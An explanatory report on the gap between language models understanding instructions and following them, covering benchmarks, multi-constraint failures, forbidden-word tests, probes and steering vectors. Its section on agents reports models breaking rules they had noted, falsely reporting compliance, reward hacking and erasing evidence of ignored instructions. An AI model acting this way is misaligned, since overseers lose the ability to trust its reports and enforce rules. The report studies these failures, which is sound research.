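# Why language models that understand an instruction still fail to carry it out

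## What does it mean to understand an instruction and not carry it out?

A large language model is a program that responds to a prompt by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Many prompts contain instructions, which set a task or limit the output, such as "answer in JSON" (a structured data format) or "use at most three sentences". Models follow most simple instructions, but when they fail, they have often read the request correctly. A model may repeat an instruction accurately, write a correct plan for meeting it, or mark down another answer for breaking it, and then break it. The knowing-doing gap is the difference between how often a model has the right information or plan and how often it acts on it.

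If a model is asked to "Name the capital of France without using the word Paris", "The city on the Seine" would be an acceptable answer. A model that answers "Paris" has the geography right but has broken the request's only restriction. Rana (2026) starts from almost the same request in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, and found in experiments on forbidden words that this failure becomes more common the more likely the model was to produce the word to begin with.

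### How a model arrives at "Paris"

The program first splits the request into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called its hidden state, or activation. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. Rana's test model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has 28 layers.

A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between tokens. At each position, it weights every token so far and adds the weighted mix of their contents to the hidden state there. This is how the hidden state at the end of the request can pick up "capital", "France" and "without". The feed-forward block then works on each hidden state separately, and can push it towards something the model learned in training, such as the link between France's capital and Paris. Both parts add to the hidden state instead of replacing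 it, so contributions for and against "Paris" end up in the same sum. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) describes the hidden state as the sum of all previous components' outputs.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into logits, one score for each possible next token. A token's probability is *e* raised to its logit, divided by the sum of *e* raised to each token's logit. Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 20 and the best alternative has 17. "Paris" is then about 20 times as likely as the alternative (*e*³). If the instruction lowers the logit for "Paris" by two points, the ratio drops to about 2.7. This is a large effect, but "Paris" is still the most likely token. The program then takes the most likely token or samples one according to the probabilities, appends it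 to the text and runs the model again.

The ban "without using the word Paris" doesn't operate as a rule unless a developer adds a word filter to the last step of generation. Otherwise, it is a handful of extra tokens whose influence on the logits competes with everything else in the prompt and in the model's training. The ban also introduces the word "Paris" into the prompt.

That training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and so learns to associate "the capital of France is" with "Paris". After this stage, the model may continue a request with another request, since that is also plausible text. Instruction tuning then teaches it to do what prompts ask. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) traces the methods from example answers, through rewards based on human feedback, to rewards from programs that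 check whether an answer meets a stated requirement. All of these methods adjust the model's existing behaviour and make compliance more likely without guaranteeing it.

### Four failures that look the same

A model complies with an instruction when its output meets the instruction, as judged by a program or a stated rule. If an instruction has several checkable requirements, each is called a constraint, and a model can meet some and miss others. Comprehension here means evidence that the model has the content of the instruction, and does not imply conscious understanding. The failure this report examines occurs when a model comprehends an instruction but does not comply with it. A wrong answer alone cannot establish this failure, because at least four other problems produce the same output.

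The model may never have received the instruction. Models take in a limited number of tokens at once, and software that manages long conversations may cut the oldest turns to make room. Researchers can rule this out by keeping the whole conversation in the prompt. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so in *ComplexIF*, which tested 14 models on conversations of four to ten user turns. The models met constraints from the opening turn as often as those stated just before the final response. This may not hold in much longer conversations. Xu and colleagues cite SEQUOR, a test with 50-turn conversations, in which accuracy falls as the conversation grows.

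A task may also exceed the model's ability. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a request for text whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted, counted and revised with the right structure in mind, but was off by one word on two of three pairs. This looks more like a failure to count accurately than a disregarded instruction. To exclude impossible tasks, Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model satisfied every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. Even so, the best of the 14 models met every constraint on just 48.4% of the tasks with program-checked constraints. Some of the weaker models' failures probably still reflect inability, because the filter doesn't show that a small model could have completed each task.

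Refusals are hard to spot in a table of scores. A program that checks for an answer in Punjabi will record a failure whether the model tried and slipped into English or declined to answer. *Eureka* (2024), an evaluation of several language models, reports that a manual reading of the responses found more refusals from Gemini 1.5 Pro on instructions about the response language. A program can also count a refusal as a success, for example when the instruction is "use no commas" and the refusal happens to contain none.

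Finally, another instruction may take priority. Many applications place a standing instruction, the system prompt, ahead of the conversation, and it usually outranks what the user types. If the system prompt requires the official name of every city, "Paris" is the compliant answer. IHEval, a benchmark discussed by Xu and colleagues, tests whether models follow this order when the two conflict. A model's default behavior, a habit from training, is not an instruction and does not excuse a failure as a higher-ranking instruction would. In *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of coding agents (models that carry out programming work with software tools), all 12 model builds scored lower on rules that opposed their observed defaults than on the rules as a whole, by an average of 5.8 percentage points.

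The France request avoids all four problems if the model receives it intact, no system prompt contradicts it, and the model can describe a city without naming it. The answer "Paris" is clearly not a refusal. We still have to show that the model understood the ban.

### What counts as evidence of comprehension

Researchers rely on four kinds of evidence that a model understands an instruction: the model restates the instruction, makes plans that follow it, recognises violations of it, or represents it internally. These draw on different abilities, so none of them implies the others.

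Restating an instruction is the easiest test of understanding to give and to pass, since the words are in the prompt and copying them may be enough. A promise to comply is even weaker evidence of understanding, because "I will follow your instructions" fits any instruction. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested instructions about how to carry out a task. Claude Sonnet 4 promised to comply in every session without a special framing, but complied in none of them.

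A plan is better evidence, because the model has to apply the instruction to the case at hand. In Claude 4.7 Opus's palindrome attempt, for example, the draft and the counts make little sense unless the model had the structure right. But a model can also comply without planning. In the same comparison, a Llama model did better on the palindrome constraint by copying mechanically, which satisfied the checker but gave little sign that the model understood the structure. Models that answer immediately leave no written plan to inspect.

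To test whether a model recognises violations, a researcher shows it a finished answer and asks whether the answer breaks the instruction. This differs from avoiding a violation because the model only has to classify existing text, whereas a model answering the France question has to keep "Paris" out while writing. Models are also unreliable classifiers. When Xu and colleagues had three models judge the same responses, any two of them agreed on 94–96% of items, but most items passed under every judge, and agreement beyond chance was only moderate (0.53 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Some of those items concerned tone and persona, where disagreement is less surprising than it would be over a forbidden word.

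The last kind of evidence comes from the model's hidden states rather than its answers. Stolfo and colleagues compared hidden states at the end of prompts in Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. Prompts about different subjects had more similar hidden states when they shared an instruction to put the answer in quotation marks than when they had no instruction. Some information about the instruction was therefore present at the point where the answer begins. This doesn't show whether the model could put that information into words.

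*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) shows how far these measures can diverge. Agarwal trained a Llama model to leave five common ingredients out of its recipes, and compliance rose from 4% to about 90%. When asked what it would avoid, the model named on average fewer than 0.2 of the five, but it predicted its own choices with 87.8% accuracy when asked which ingredients it would use. How much the model seemed able to report therefore depended on how the question was put. Because the ban came from training and not from a prompt, the result is better evidence about the measures than about instructions.

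### Reading hidden states and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's hidden states, such as whether its next answer will follow the instruction. They train it on cases with known outcomes and test it on new ones. They usually measure its performance by AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

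Probe results depend heavily on how the probe is tested, and they need a suitable baseline. In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained probes on hidden states from before the answer began. Across four models, the AUC was 0.74 to 0.88 when the tasks were new but the type of instruction was familiar, and 0.50 to 0.56 when the type was new. Agarwal's best probe predicted with 83.8% accuracy which ingredients the model would avoid, but guessing from each ingredient's usual rate, without looking at the hidden states, gives 77.4%.

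Even a probe that beats its baseline shows only that information is present. The model may never use that information, or the probe may have detected something that merely accompanies it. To find out what the information causes, researchers have to intervene by changing something inside the model and observing the output.

One way to push a model toward following an instruction is to add a steering vector, a direction in the space of hidden states, while the model generates its answer. Stolfo and colleagues make one by running many requests with and without an instruction and averaging the change that the instruction makes to the hidden states. They rescale the result and add it at one layer, at every token position.

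Attention steering increases the attention weights on chosen prompt tokens, such as those in "without using the word Paris", so that they have more influence on the model's output. It doesn't change the wording of the prompt.

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. A researcher might run the France question with and without the ban, then copy the state at one layer from the unrestricted run into the restricted one. If "Paris" becomes more likely, the overwritten state carried some of the ban's effect.

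These interventions support different conclusions. A successful steering vector shows that a direction can change behaviour, but the model may not rely on that direction without the intervention. A large enough push in almost any direction will change behaviour in some way, so Heo and colleagues compared their adjustments with random ones. Patching is closer to how the model normally operates because it inserts a state that the model itself produced, although in a setting where that state would not normally occur.

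### IFEval

Many experiments on these questions take their instructions from IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It uses only "verifiable instructions", which are single constraints that a short program can check. The 25 types include forbidden keywords, word counts, JSON output, a given response language, all-lowercase text and no commas. Zhou and colleagues attached one to three of these instructions to each base request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and edited the results by hand. This gave 541 prompts, which contain 834 constraints according to *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026).

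Researchers count successes in several ways. Prompt-level accuracy requires a response to meet every constraint in the prompt, while instruction-level accuracy counts each constraint separately. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring also accepts a response that passes after the program removes formatting marks, the first line or the last line. This gives credit for a correct postscript in bold type, but it can also accept an answer that is too long. Published figures do not always use the same measure. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), for instance, reports the average of strict prompt-level and strict instruction-level accuracy.

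In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% and Google's PaLM 2 S 43.1% on the strict prompt-level measure. Scores have since risen. In February 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* reported 94.8 for GPT-5.2, 93.5 for Gemini 3 Pro and 90.9 for Claude 4.5 Opus. By November, LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, listed 96.7 for Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

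Models still often fail to follow checkable instructions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argues that most models have overfitted to IFEval's 25 instruction types, and introduces IFBench, which uses 58 new ones. In the Alibaba Cloud comparison, GPT-5.2 drops to 75.4 on IFBench and Claude 4.5 Opus to 58.0. Newer models have trouble too. Goldstein and colleagues asked models to draft documents under many constraints and scored each draft mainly on the share of constraints it met. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 when each constraint applied to one section, but 0.71 when the constraints applied to the whole text. Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.65 on the whole-text version, and Kimi K3 averaged 0.84.

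IFEval has thus lost most of its value for ranking the strongest models. It remains useful for experiments on smaller open models, whose hidden states researchers can read and change. Stolfo and colleagues used its format, length and keyword constraints. Heo and colleagues reduced it to five constraint types and paired each with the same 100 tasks, so that a probe would not pick up the subject of a request instead of the instruction attached to it.

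## How can we tell from behaviour that an instruction was understood but not followed?

Counting broken instructions does not show whether a model understood them. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) gave 13 models, none newer than GPT-5, 600 workplace support questions along with rules on format, tone and subject matter. GPT-5 did best but still committed 660 violations, more than one per answer on average. The study did not test whether the models had understood the rules they broke, and Claude Sonnet 4, which counted the violations, was also one of the models being tested.

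A researcher also needs evidence that the model understood the instruction. The failed answer may provide it, if it is nearly right or if the model wrote out a correct plan first. The researcher can also compare answers with and without the instruction. If telling the model not to say "Paris" makes the word much rarer, the instruction has affected the output, even if "Paris" still appears occasionally.

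### Nearly right answers

In August 2026, Mariya Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* tested 15 models on short texts with one to twelve constraints each. The constraints came from 36 types, including exact word counts, banned letters, sentences in alphabetical order and logic puzzles to solve in JSON. A prompt with four constraints might ask for an essay on renewable energy that has three paragraphs, avoids the letter "e", uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Software filtered out contradictory combinations and checked the answers, so no language model was used as a judge.

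For each constraint, the software recorded a pass or fail and a partial score. A text of 48 words fails a target of 50 but scores about 96%. When the instruction was never to use the same word twice, the average partial score was 78.6%, but only 28.4% of answers passed. For a JSON description of a scene, the two figures were almost identical (67.9% and 67.7%). Vasileva calls the difference between the two figures the "comprehension-maintenance gap", taking a high partial score to show that the model understood the constraint and a fail to show that it could not keep following it. As more constraints were added, pass rates tended to fall faster for those with a wider gap.

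A model can get a partial score on some instructions even if it ignores them. If the instruction is to use no word more than once, many words in a short text will comply anyway. The same is true of an instruction to avoid the letter "k", which is rare in ordinary English. For such constraints, a partial score is evidence of comprehension only if it beats the score of texts that the same model writes without the instruction. A near miss on a word count is stronger evidence, because a model that ignored a target of 50 words would be unlikely to stop at 48.

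Claude 4.7 Opus's near miss on the palindrome of word counts is better evidence, because the model wrote down its working. It wrote that its second sentence had 11 words where the pattern needed 10, and revised the sentence. The seven sentences ended up with 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words. This is only one attempt, and we can't tell from it how many of the other failures were similar.

Some failures to follow an instruction are certainly not failures to understand it. Vasileva sorted 5,267 failures on the banned-letter constraint and found that 989 were refusals. In another 210, the model used the forbidden letter by restating the rule, as in "no letter 'k'", which shows that it had read the instruction. Token limits also lowered some models' scores. Most models were limited to 4,096 tokens per answer, and raising the limit to 16,384 moved Claude 4.7 Opus from tenth place to second.

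### Is there a sudden collapse?

Vasileva describes the result as a "phase transition", a term from physics for abrupt changes such as freezing. On average, the models passed 70.7% of prompts with one constraint but met every constraint in only 5.7% of prompts with eight. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, had a success rate below half at seven constraints. For 12 of the 15 models, the rate fell below half at three or fewer.

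Much of the failure to meet several constraints at once comes from compounding. If a model meets each constraint with probability *p*, and its successes are independent, it meets all *k* constraints with probability *p*ᵏ. A model that meets each of eight constraints 90% of the time will therefore meet all eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), even if the constraints don't interfere with each other.

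Whether the data fall below this baseline depends on which pass rate we compound. We can use a model's pass rate on prompts with a single constraint, or its pass rate per constraint on prompts with eight, which includes any effect of having to follow the other seven. The comparison below compounds the published rates separately for each model and then averages the results.

| All eight constraints met | Average of 15 models |
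|---|---|
| Predicted from pass rates on single constraints | about 15% |
| Observed | 5.7% |
| Predicted from pass rates per constraint in prompts with eight | about 1.5% |

When given several constraints at once, the models do worse than their results on single constraints would suggest, because each constraint gets harder to meet as more are added. GPT-5.5's pass rate per constraint drops from 98.4% to 80.2%, and the average for all models drops to 40.7%. Harder constraints in the longer prompts don't seem to explain the drop, since Vasileva found that average difficulty did not differ significantly with the number of constraints.

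Once we allow for that decline, the observed result is above the baseline, probably because failures cluster. A wrong number of sentences breaks every constraint that depends on the sentence count, and a refusal or a cut-off answer can break nearly every constraint. When failures are concentrated in the same answers, more of the other answers are entirely correct. The clustering is weak for most pairs of constraints, with an average correlation of 0.067, but even a small departure from independence matters over eight constraints.

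The share of fully correct answers falls as constraints are added, with no threshold at which it suddenly collapses. Vasileva fits the decline with an exponential in which each extra constraint removes about 31% of the remaining successes, so the drop from one constraint to two is larger in percentage points than any later drop. The overall decline looks dramatic because these losses compound. Vasileva warns that reliability breaks down beyond five or six constraints, but this is where the two best models cross 50%, and a different cut-off would give a different number.

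### Taboo: a ban that mostly works

In the game of Taboo, a player describes a word for others to guess without using any of the related words listed on a card. This is a hard version of the France question, since the forbidden words are the ones that come to mind first. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave 194 Italian Taboo cards to two open models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, and ran gpt-oss-20b with and without reasoning before the answer. They also asked for descriptions with no words banned, which provides the comparison that partial scores lack.

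| Model | Valid descriptions, no ban | Valid descriptions, with ban | Forbidden word used verbatim, no ban | Forbidden word used verbatim, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% | 52.1% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 55.2% | 16.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% | 45.9% | 1.0% |

Without the ban, the models used a forbidden word in about half of their descriptions. With the ban, Gemma and the reasoning version of gpt-oss almost never did. The paper's text gives the last figure in the table as zero, a difference of only about two cards. The figure for valid descriptions slightly understates compliance, because a valid description also had to avoid the target word, which the prompt did not forbid.

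The ban also covered any word with the same root as a forbidden one, and people find that part hard too. When Candussio and colleagues had human players describe cards on the spot, 18% of the 39 descriptions contained a forbidden word or one with the same root. The rate fell to 2.5% when players had time to think. They presumably knew the rules of Taboo, so an occasional slip is weak evidence that a speaker, or a model, has a special problem acting on what it knows.

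Avoiding banned words was also the easiest of the 36 constraint types in Vasileva's study. Models did so in 89.7% of answers overall, and in 87.4% when the prompt contained eight or more constraints. This seems to conflict with Rana's finding that a ban fails more often when the model was already likely to use the forbidden word. The difference is probably that a Taboo description can be written in many ways without the forbidden word, whereas the capital of France has one obvious name. For most requests to avoid a word, the gap is small. The exception in the table is gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, which used a forbidden word in 16% of its descriptions.

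### Agents that write down a rule and break it

In a writing task, it is often unclear whether the model could have done better. A researcher can remove this doubt by designing a task in which an agent can comply simply by stopping. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 office scenarios in which the agent cannot finish its job without breaking a rule. In one, the agent has to pay out a research grant that needs two signatures but has only one. Sometimes the user states the rule in the request, and sometimes it appears only in an internal document that the request refers to. In half of these runs, the agent also had instructions to see the task through and received automatic reminders if it stopped early.

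The 12 open models in the test broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it was in a document, and in 43.6% when they also had instructions to persist. When the user stated the same rule, they broke it in 4.7% of runs without those instructions and 8.5% with them.

Most agents that broke a document's rule had read it first. In 98.3% of violations in the runs with instructions to persist, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. A judge model read a sample of 98 of these violations and found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down before acting. In the grant scenario, Gemma 4 12B noted that a special payment route was only for re-sending payments that a bank had returned, then used that route to pay the grant. When the user stated the signature rule, the same model held back the payment through six reminders.

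The agents had two conflicting requests, and in the judged sample they usually cited the user's goal to justify breaking the rule. The user had no authority to waive the second signature, so finishing the job did not excuse skipping it, as a higher-ranking instruction would have. The agents seem to have given the user's request too much weight and the document's rule too little. Violations were uncommon where the rule came from the user, as in the France question.

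Agents sometimes admit afterwards that they violated an instruction. Lee and colleagues examined the final reports from 178 violations. In 67 of them the agent disclosed the violation, often with a justification, and in 60 it falsely reported that it had complied. In most of the rest it described the action without calling it a violation. An admission is good evidence that the model understood the instruction, since it recognised its own breach. A false report could be concealment or a mistake.

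However, these reports are not a stable measure, because whether a model admits a violation evidently depends a good deal on the situation. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tested four open models on other scenarios, and they broke the rule in 2% to 13% of episodes after reading the fact that made the action a violation. Gemma 4 26B then gave a false report 5% of the time, whereas Lee and colleagues found false reports after 12 of its 20 violations. Qwen3.8-27B gave false reports more often in *The Agent Knew* (46% of cases) than in *Unfinished-Bench* (none of ten).

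More capable models behave in similar ways. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. One form of this is reward hacking, in which an agent passes the literal test of success without doing the job as intended. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an article about METR's findings, describes an Anthropic agent that did this after a programmer had told it not to cheat or use workarounds. An OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase the evidence. The erasure suggests that the model had registered the instruction, because otherwise it would have had nothing to hide. *Quickly assessing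 reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* reports that an earlier model, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, often behaved this way even when instructed not to. These incidents show that frontier models sometimes ignore such instructions, but not how often.

### Tracking and choice

In both the palindrome and the unsigned grant examples, the model understood the request, but the two failures are different. In a tracking failure, the model cannot keep track of something it needs in order to comply, such as a running word count. In a choice failure, the model could comply but does something else. "Choice" here means only that the model was able to comply, not that it deliberated or wanted anything.

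To test whether a model lacked the skill to comply, a researcher can change the situation while keeping the required skill the same. If compliance improves sharply, the model already had the skill. *Unfinished-Bench* comes close to this test, since stopping is no harder when the rule is in a document than when the user states it. But the user's version also spelled out which items the rule covered, so part of the difference in compliance may come from agents that didn't realize the document's rule applied to their case. That can't explain the whole difference, because many agents wrote the rule down before breaking it.

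In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026), agents broke rules in 65.3% of runs when the user simply delegated the work, but in 41.7% when the user asked for the basis of each action, and they were no less capable at the work itself. The questions may have worked partly as reminders, but they cannot have given the agents an ability they lacked. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes another model that probably could have followed its instructions but didn't. A chatbot for personal reflection was told to ask gently challenging questions, which involves no counting, but it did so in only 1.2% of its turns, perhaps because of a habit from training.

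The evidence for tracking failures comes mainly from Vasileva's study. On average, models met exact word counts at most 15% of the time, but they obeyed bans on a single word, which need no running total, about 90% of the time. Allowing five attempts at each prompt raised success by at most 22 to 24 percentage points in three models, whereas it would have added more than 50 if the failures had been random and independent. Telling models to plan first made no consistent difference. When they checked and revised a finished answer, DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 11.5 points, GPT-5.5 gained 3.7 and Claude 4.7 Opus gained nothing. These results suggest that the models lacked a skill that a reminder of the instruction would not have supplied.

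Failures to avoid forbidden letters and words fit neither description well. If models lost track of a banned letter, violations should become more common later in the answer, but about 70% of the genuine ones came in the first fifth. There is also no competing goal, as there is for an agent with a job to finish. In the Taboo study, gpt-oss-20b could avoid nearly all the forbidden words when it reasoned first. Since it had the ability, its failures without reasoning count as failures of choice by the test above, though nothing in those answers looks like a decision to break the rule. Even when models reason first, they sometimes state a rule in their reasoning and break it in the answer. The ban may have lowered the forbidden word's logit by too little, or it may not have affected that logit at all, and the text would be exactly the same in either case.

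## Can a vector taken from the model's own activations do more than the instruction?

If researchers can isolate the change that an instruction makes to a model's hidden states, they can add more of it and see whether compliance improves. An improvement would suggest that the instruction failed because the prompt hadn't fully brought out an ability the model already had.

### Three comparisons

The claim that steering improves instruction following can mean several things, depending on what the researcher compares the steering vector with.

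One option is to delete the instruction from the prompt and add the vector instead. Comparing the vector alone with the instruction alone shows how much of the instruction's effect the vector reproduces. *RealControlBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of steering. Each prompt contains only a question, and the vector has to produce one of five checkable properties, such as a capitalisation pattern or an exact string of text. A vector can do much better than a prompt with no instruction and still do much worse than the instruction.

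Researchers can also use the vector together with the instruction. If the model complies more often with both than with the instruction alone, it was capable of more compliance than the instruction produced. But this doesn't show that the vector was necessary, because moving the instruction to the end of the prompt or marking it with asterisks might have worked as well. To find out, researchers have to compare the vector with better prompts, and most have not.

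### Making a vector for "answer in JSON"

Stolfo and colleagues start from pairs of prompts that differ only in the instruction. One prompt might be "List some facts about Lionel Messi", and its partner asks for the same facts in valid JSON. They run the model on both and record the hidden state at the last input token, just before the answer begins. Call this state *h* without the instruction and *h*⁺ with it. The difference *h*⁺ − *h* contains the effect of asking for JSON, along with anything peculiar to a request about Messi. Averaging over *N* requests on different subjects removes most of what is peculiar to each one:

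*v* = (1/*N*) Σ (*h*⁺ − *h*)

Dividing *v* by its own length gives a direction of length 1:

*u* = *v* / ‖*v*‖

The next step is to decide how far to push. The dot product of a hidden state with *u* (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results) measures how far the state already extends in the JSON direction. Let *z* be the average of this measure over the prompts that ask for JSON. For a new request, in which some token has the hidden state *x*, the strength of the push is

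*c* = *z* − *x*·*u*

and the new state is *x* + *cu*. Because *u* has length 1, the new state extends exactly *z* in the JSON direction. If the typical level is 12 and a state is at 5, the push is 7, and if the state is already at 12, nothing changes. Stolfo and colleagues do this at every token but at only one layer, which they choose by trying several on separate requests and checking that the text stays fluent.

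The formula limits what the vector can add when the prompt also contains the instruction. At the last input token, such prompts are already at the typical level on average, so the vector adds about zero there on average. It can strengthen the instruction's effect only where that effect is weaker than usual, perhaps because the instruction registered poorly in a particular prompt or because its effect faded as the answer went on.

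Stolfo and colleagues also examined what the vectors contain by passing them through the step that turns hidden states into logits. In Phi-3, the JSON vector produces high logits for opening brackets and the token "json". The vector for answering in Urdu produces high logits for "Islam" and "Pakistan", English words associated with the language. A vector can evidently pick up an instruction's associations as well as the requested behaviour.

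### The vector alone does worse than the words

Stolfo and colleagues tested format instructions from IFEval on four small models, using loose scoring. With neither the written instruction nor the vector, about 10% of answers met the instruction by accident, for example because a short answer contained no commas. The vector alone raised this to about 30%. The written instruction alone raised it to between 60% and 90%, and adding the vector to it clearly helped in two of the four models.

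In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) reran the method on the same models and compared it with vectors they trained. The table gives the percentage of answers that complied, averaged over instruction types.

| | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither words nor vector | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Averaged vector alone | 29.0 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 30.8 |
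| Trained vector alone, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Trained vectors alone, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Words alone | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Words plus averaged vector | 81.7 | 79.0 | 62.5 | 88.7 |
| Words plus trained vector, one layer | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

The averaged vector can't replace the written instruction, partly because averaging erases details. For example, the vector for ending a response with a given sentence is averaged over instructions with different sentences, so it can't specify "Is there anything else I can help you with?" Averaging also erases the required number of sections or bullet points. The method suits JSON better because every request for JSON is for the same format.

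The method also pushes every token to the same level, whereas words have a more uneven effect. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the change that a prompt makes to the hidden state at each token of an answer, and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. They therefore trained a formula that sets the strength separately for each token:

*x* + *α* · max(0, *w*·*x* + *b*) · *d*

Here *d* is the steering direction, *w* and *b* determine from the current state how strongly to steer, and *α* scales the result. For each instruction, the researchers collected answers in which the model had followed it. They then removed the instruction from the prompt and adjusted *d*, *w* and *b* until the steered model gave those answers a high probability.

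Training the vector nearly closes the gap between using it alone and using the written instruction alone in Phi-3, and closes it in Gemma 2 2B and Mistral. Gemma 2 9B still does much better with the written instruction. When the instruction is present too, the trained vector adds between 7 and 24 percentage points. The trained vector is arguably no longer a pure reading of the model's activations, because it takes a small amount of extra training, with several thousand adjustable numbers for each instruction. But the training answers came from the model itself, so they can't have taught it to write JSON, and many of its failures with the instruction alone were probably not due to a lack of skill.

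Steering can make answers worse. Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers using five yes-or-no questions about each request. Steering usually lowered the scores slightly, about as much as adding the instruction in words did. A few steered answers became repetitive or nonsensical. In Heyman and Vandeputte's test, adding the trained vector to the written instruction lowered Mistral's coherence score from 81.5 to 75.5 but hardly changed Gemma 2 9B's.

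All four models are small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and the largest gained least from the trained vector because it already followed the written instructions well. Larger models that comply with nearly every format instruction have little to gain on this test. They might gain more on harder tasks where they still fail, but those tasks often require counting or coordinating several constraints, and a vector that pushes the output towards JSON or lowercase text does not provide those abilities.

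### Length limits and forbidden words

A vector can adjust the length of a response by degrees. Stolfo and colleagues built a vector from general requests for brevity, such as "The answer should be brief", and added it at different strengths. Without steering, Phi-3 answered a request for a film plot with 15 sentences and 324 words. At a strength of 20 it wrote three sentences, and at 40 a single sentence of 23 words. They then gave the model 200 requests that stated limits of one to five sentences, and the brevity vector improved compliance at every limit.

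The vector made answers shorter in general, and shorter answers are more likely to fall under a maximum. The same vector, at a strength of 20, was used for every limit, so it contained no information about whether the limit was two sentences or five. The result therefore doesn't show that the vector improved the model's counting, though a researcher who looked only at the compliance rate could mistake it for a better grasp of the instruction.

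Stolfo and colleagues also made vectors for including a particular word, using only 20 example prompts per word, and these worked as expected. To make vectors for excluding a word, they subtracted the hidden states of ordinary prompts from those of prompts that banned the word. These vectors raised the banned word's logit, so adding them would have made the word more likely. For the France question, the same method would give a vector for "without using the word Paris" that pushes the model towards "Paris".

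The solution was to make a vector for including the word and subtract it from the model's activations. This reduced the use of forbidden words whether or not the prompt contained the ban. In one example, a model wrote "steps" in a guide to a piece of business software despite an instruction not to use "step". With the subtraction, it wrote "comprehensive guide" instead.

The failed vector is a clue to how bans work. In the Taboo experiment, a ban in the prompt made forbidden words much rarer, so its overall effect can't be to promote them. But averaging the ban's effect at the last input token mainly preserves the presence of the word. This method must miss whatever turns "Paris" into "not Paris", perhaps because it happens at other tokens or in later layers. A ban would then depend on that extra process to overcome the attention it has drawn to the word, whereas a request to include a word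 doesn't need one.

Vectors can also be combined, and they can transfer between models. Steering Phi-3 towards a format and a shorter length at the same time, at separate layers, improved compliance with both. Vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 also improved compliance in the base versions, which had only been pretrained. In the 2B model, they worked better than vectors from the base model's own activations. The base models could therefore already produce these formats, and the vectors from the tuned models gave them a clearer signal to do so.

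### Does a model know that it will fail?

An averaged vector reflects whether the prompt contains an instruction. Heo and colleagues instead looked for the difference between prompts the model would obey and those it wouldn't. Their probe predicted compliance fairly well on new tasks but was close to guessing on new types of instruction. Training on more types didn't help. With 23 types, the average AUC on unseen types was between 0.44 and 0.57.

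They then used the probe's weights as a steering direction, adding a small multiple of them to the hidden state in the last layer. For comparison, they steered in random directions and, in two models, in the opposite direction. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the instruction.

| | No push | Random direction | Probe's direction | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57 | 55 | 59 | not tested |
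| Llama 2 13B | 61 | 54 | 65 | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 56 | 64 | 54 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 71 | 63 | 74 | 60 |

The gains are consistent but small, at 2 to 6 percentage points. They may also be slightly too high, since Heo and colleagues trained the direction on the same data they tested it on. With separate training and test data, the results were similar but a little worse. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction did only slightly more harm than pushing them in a random one. If this direction controlled whether a model complies, reversing it should do much more damage, although Heo and colleagues kept the reversed push weak to protect the quality of the answers.

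Heo and colleagues conclude that models may recognise internally, before they start to answer, whether they will follow an instruction. A simpler explanation for much of the result is that the probe may have learned to recognise the type of instruction. Some of the five types were far harder than others. Phi-3 always used a word the required number of times but ended with a required sentence only 14% of the time. Ranking each answer by its type's published success rate, with no other information, would give the following AUCs.

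| | Probe on new tasks | Type of instruction only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.88 | 0.91 |

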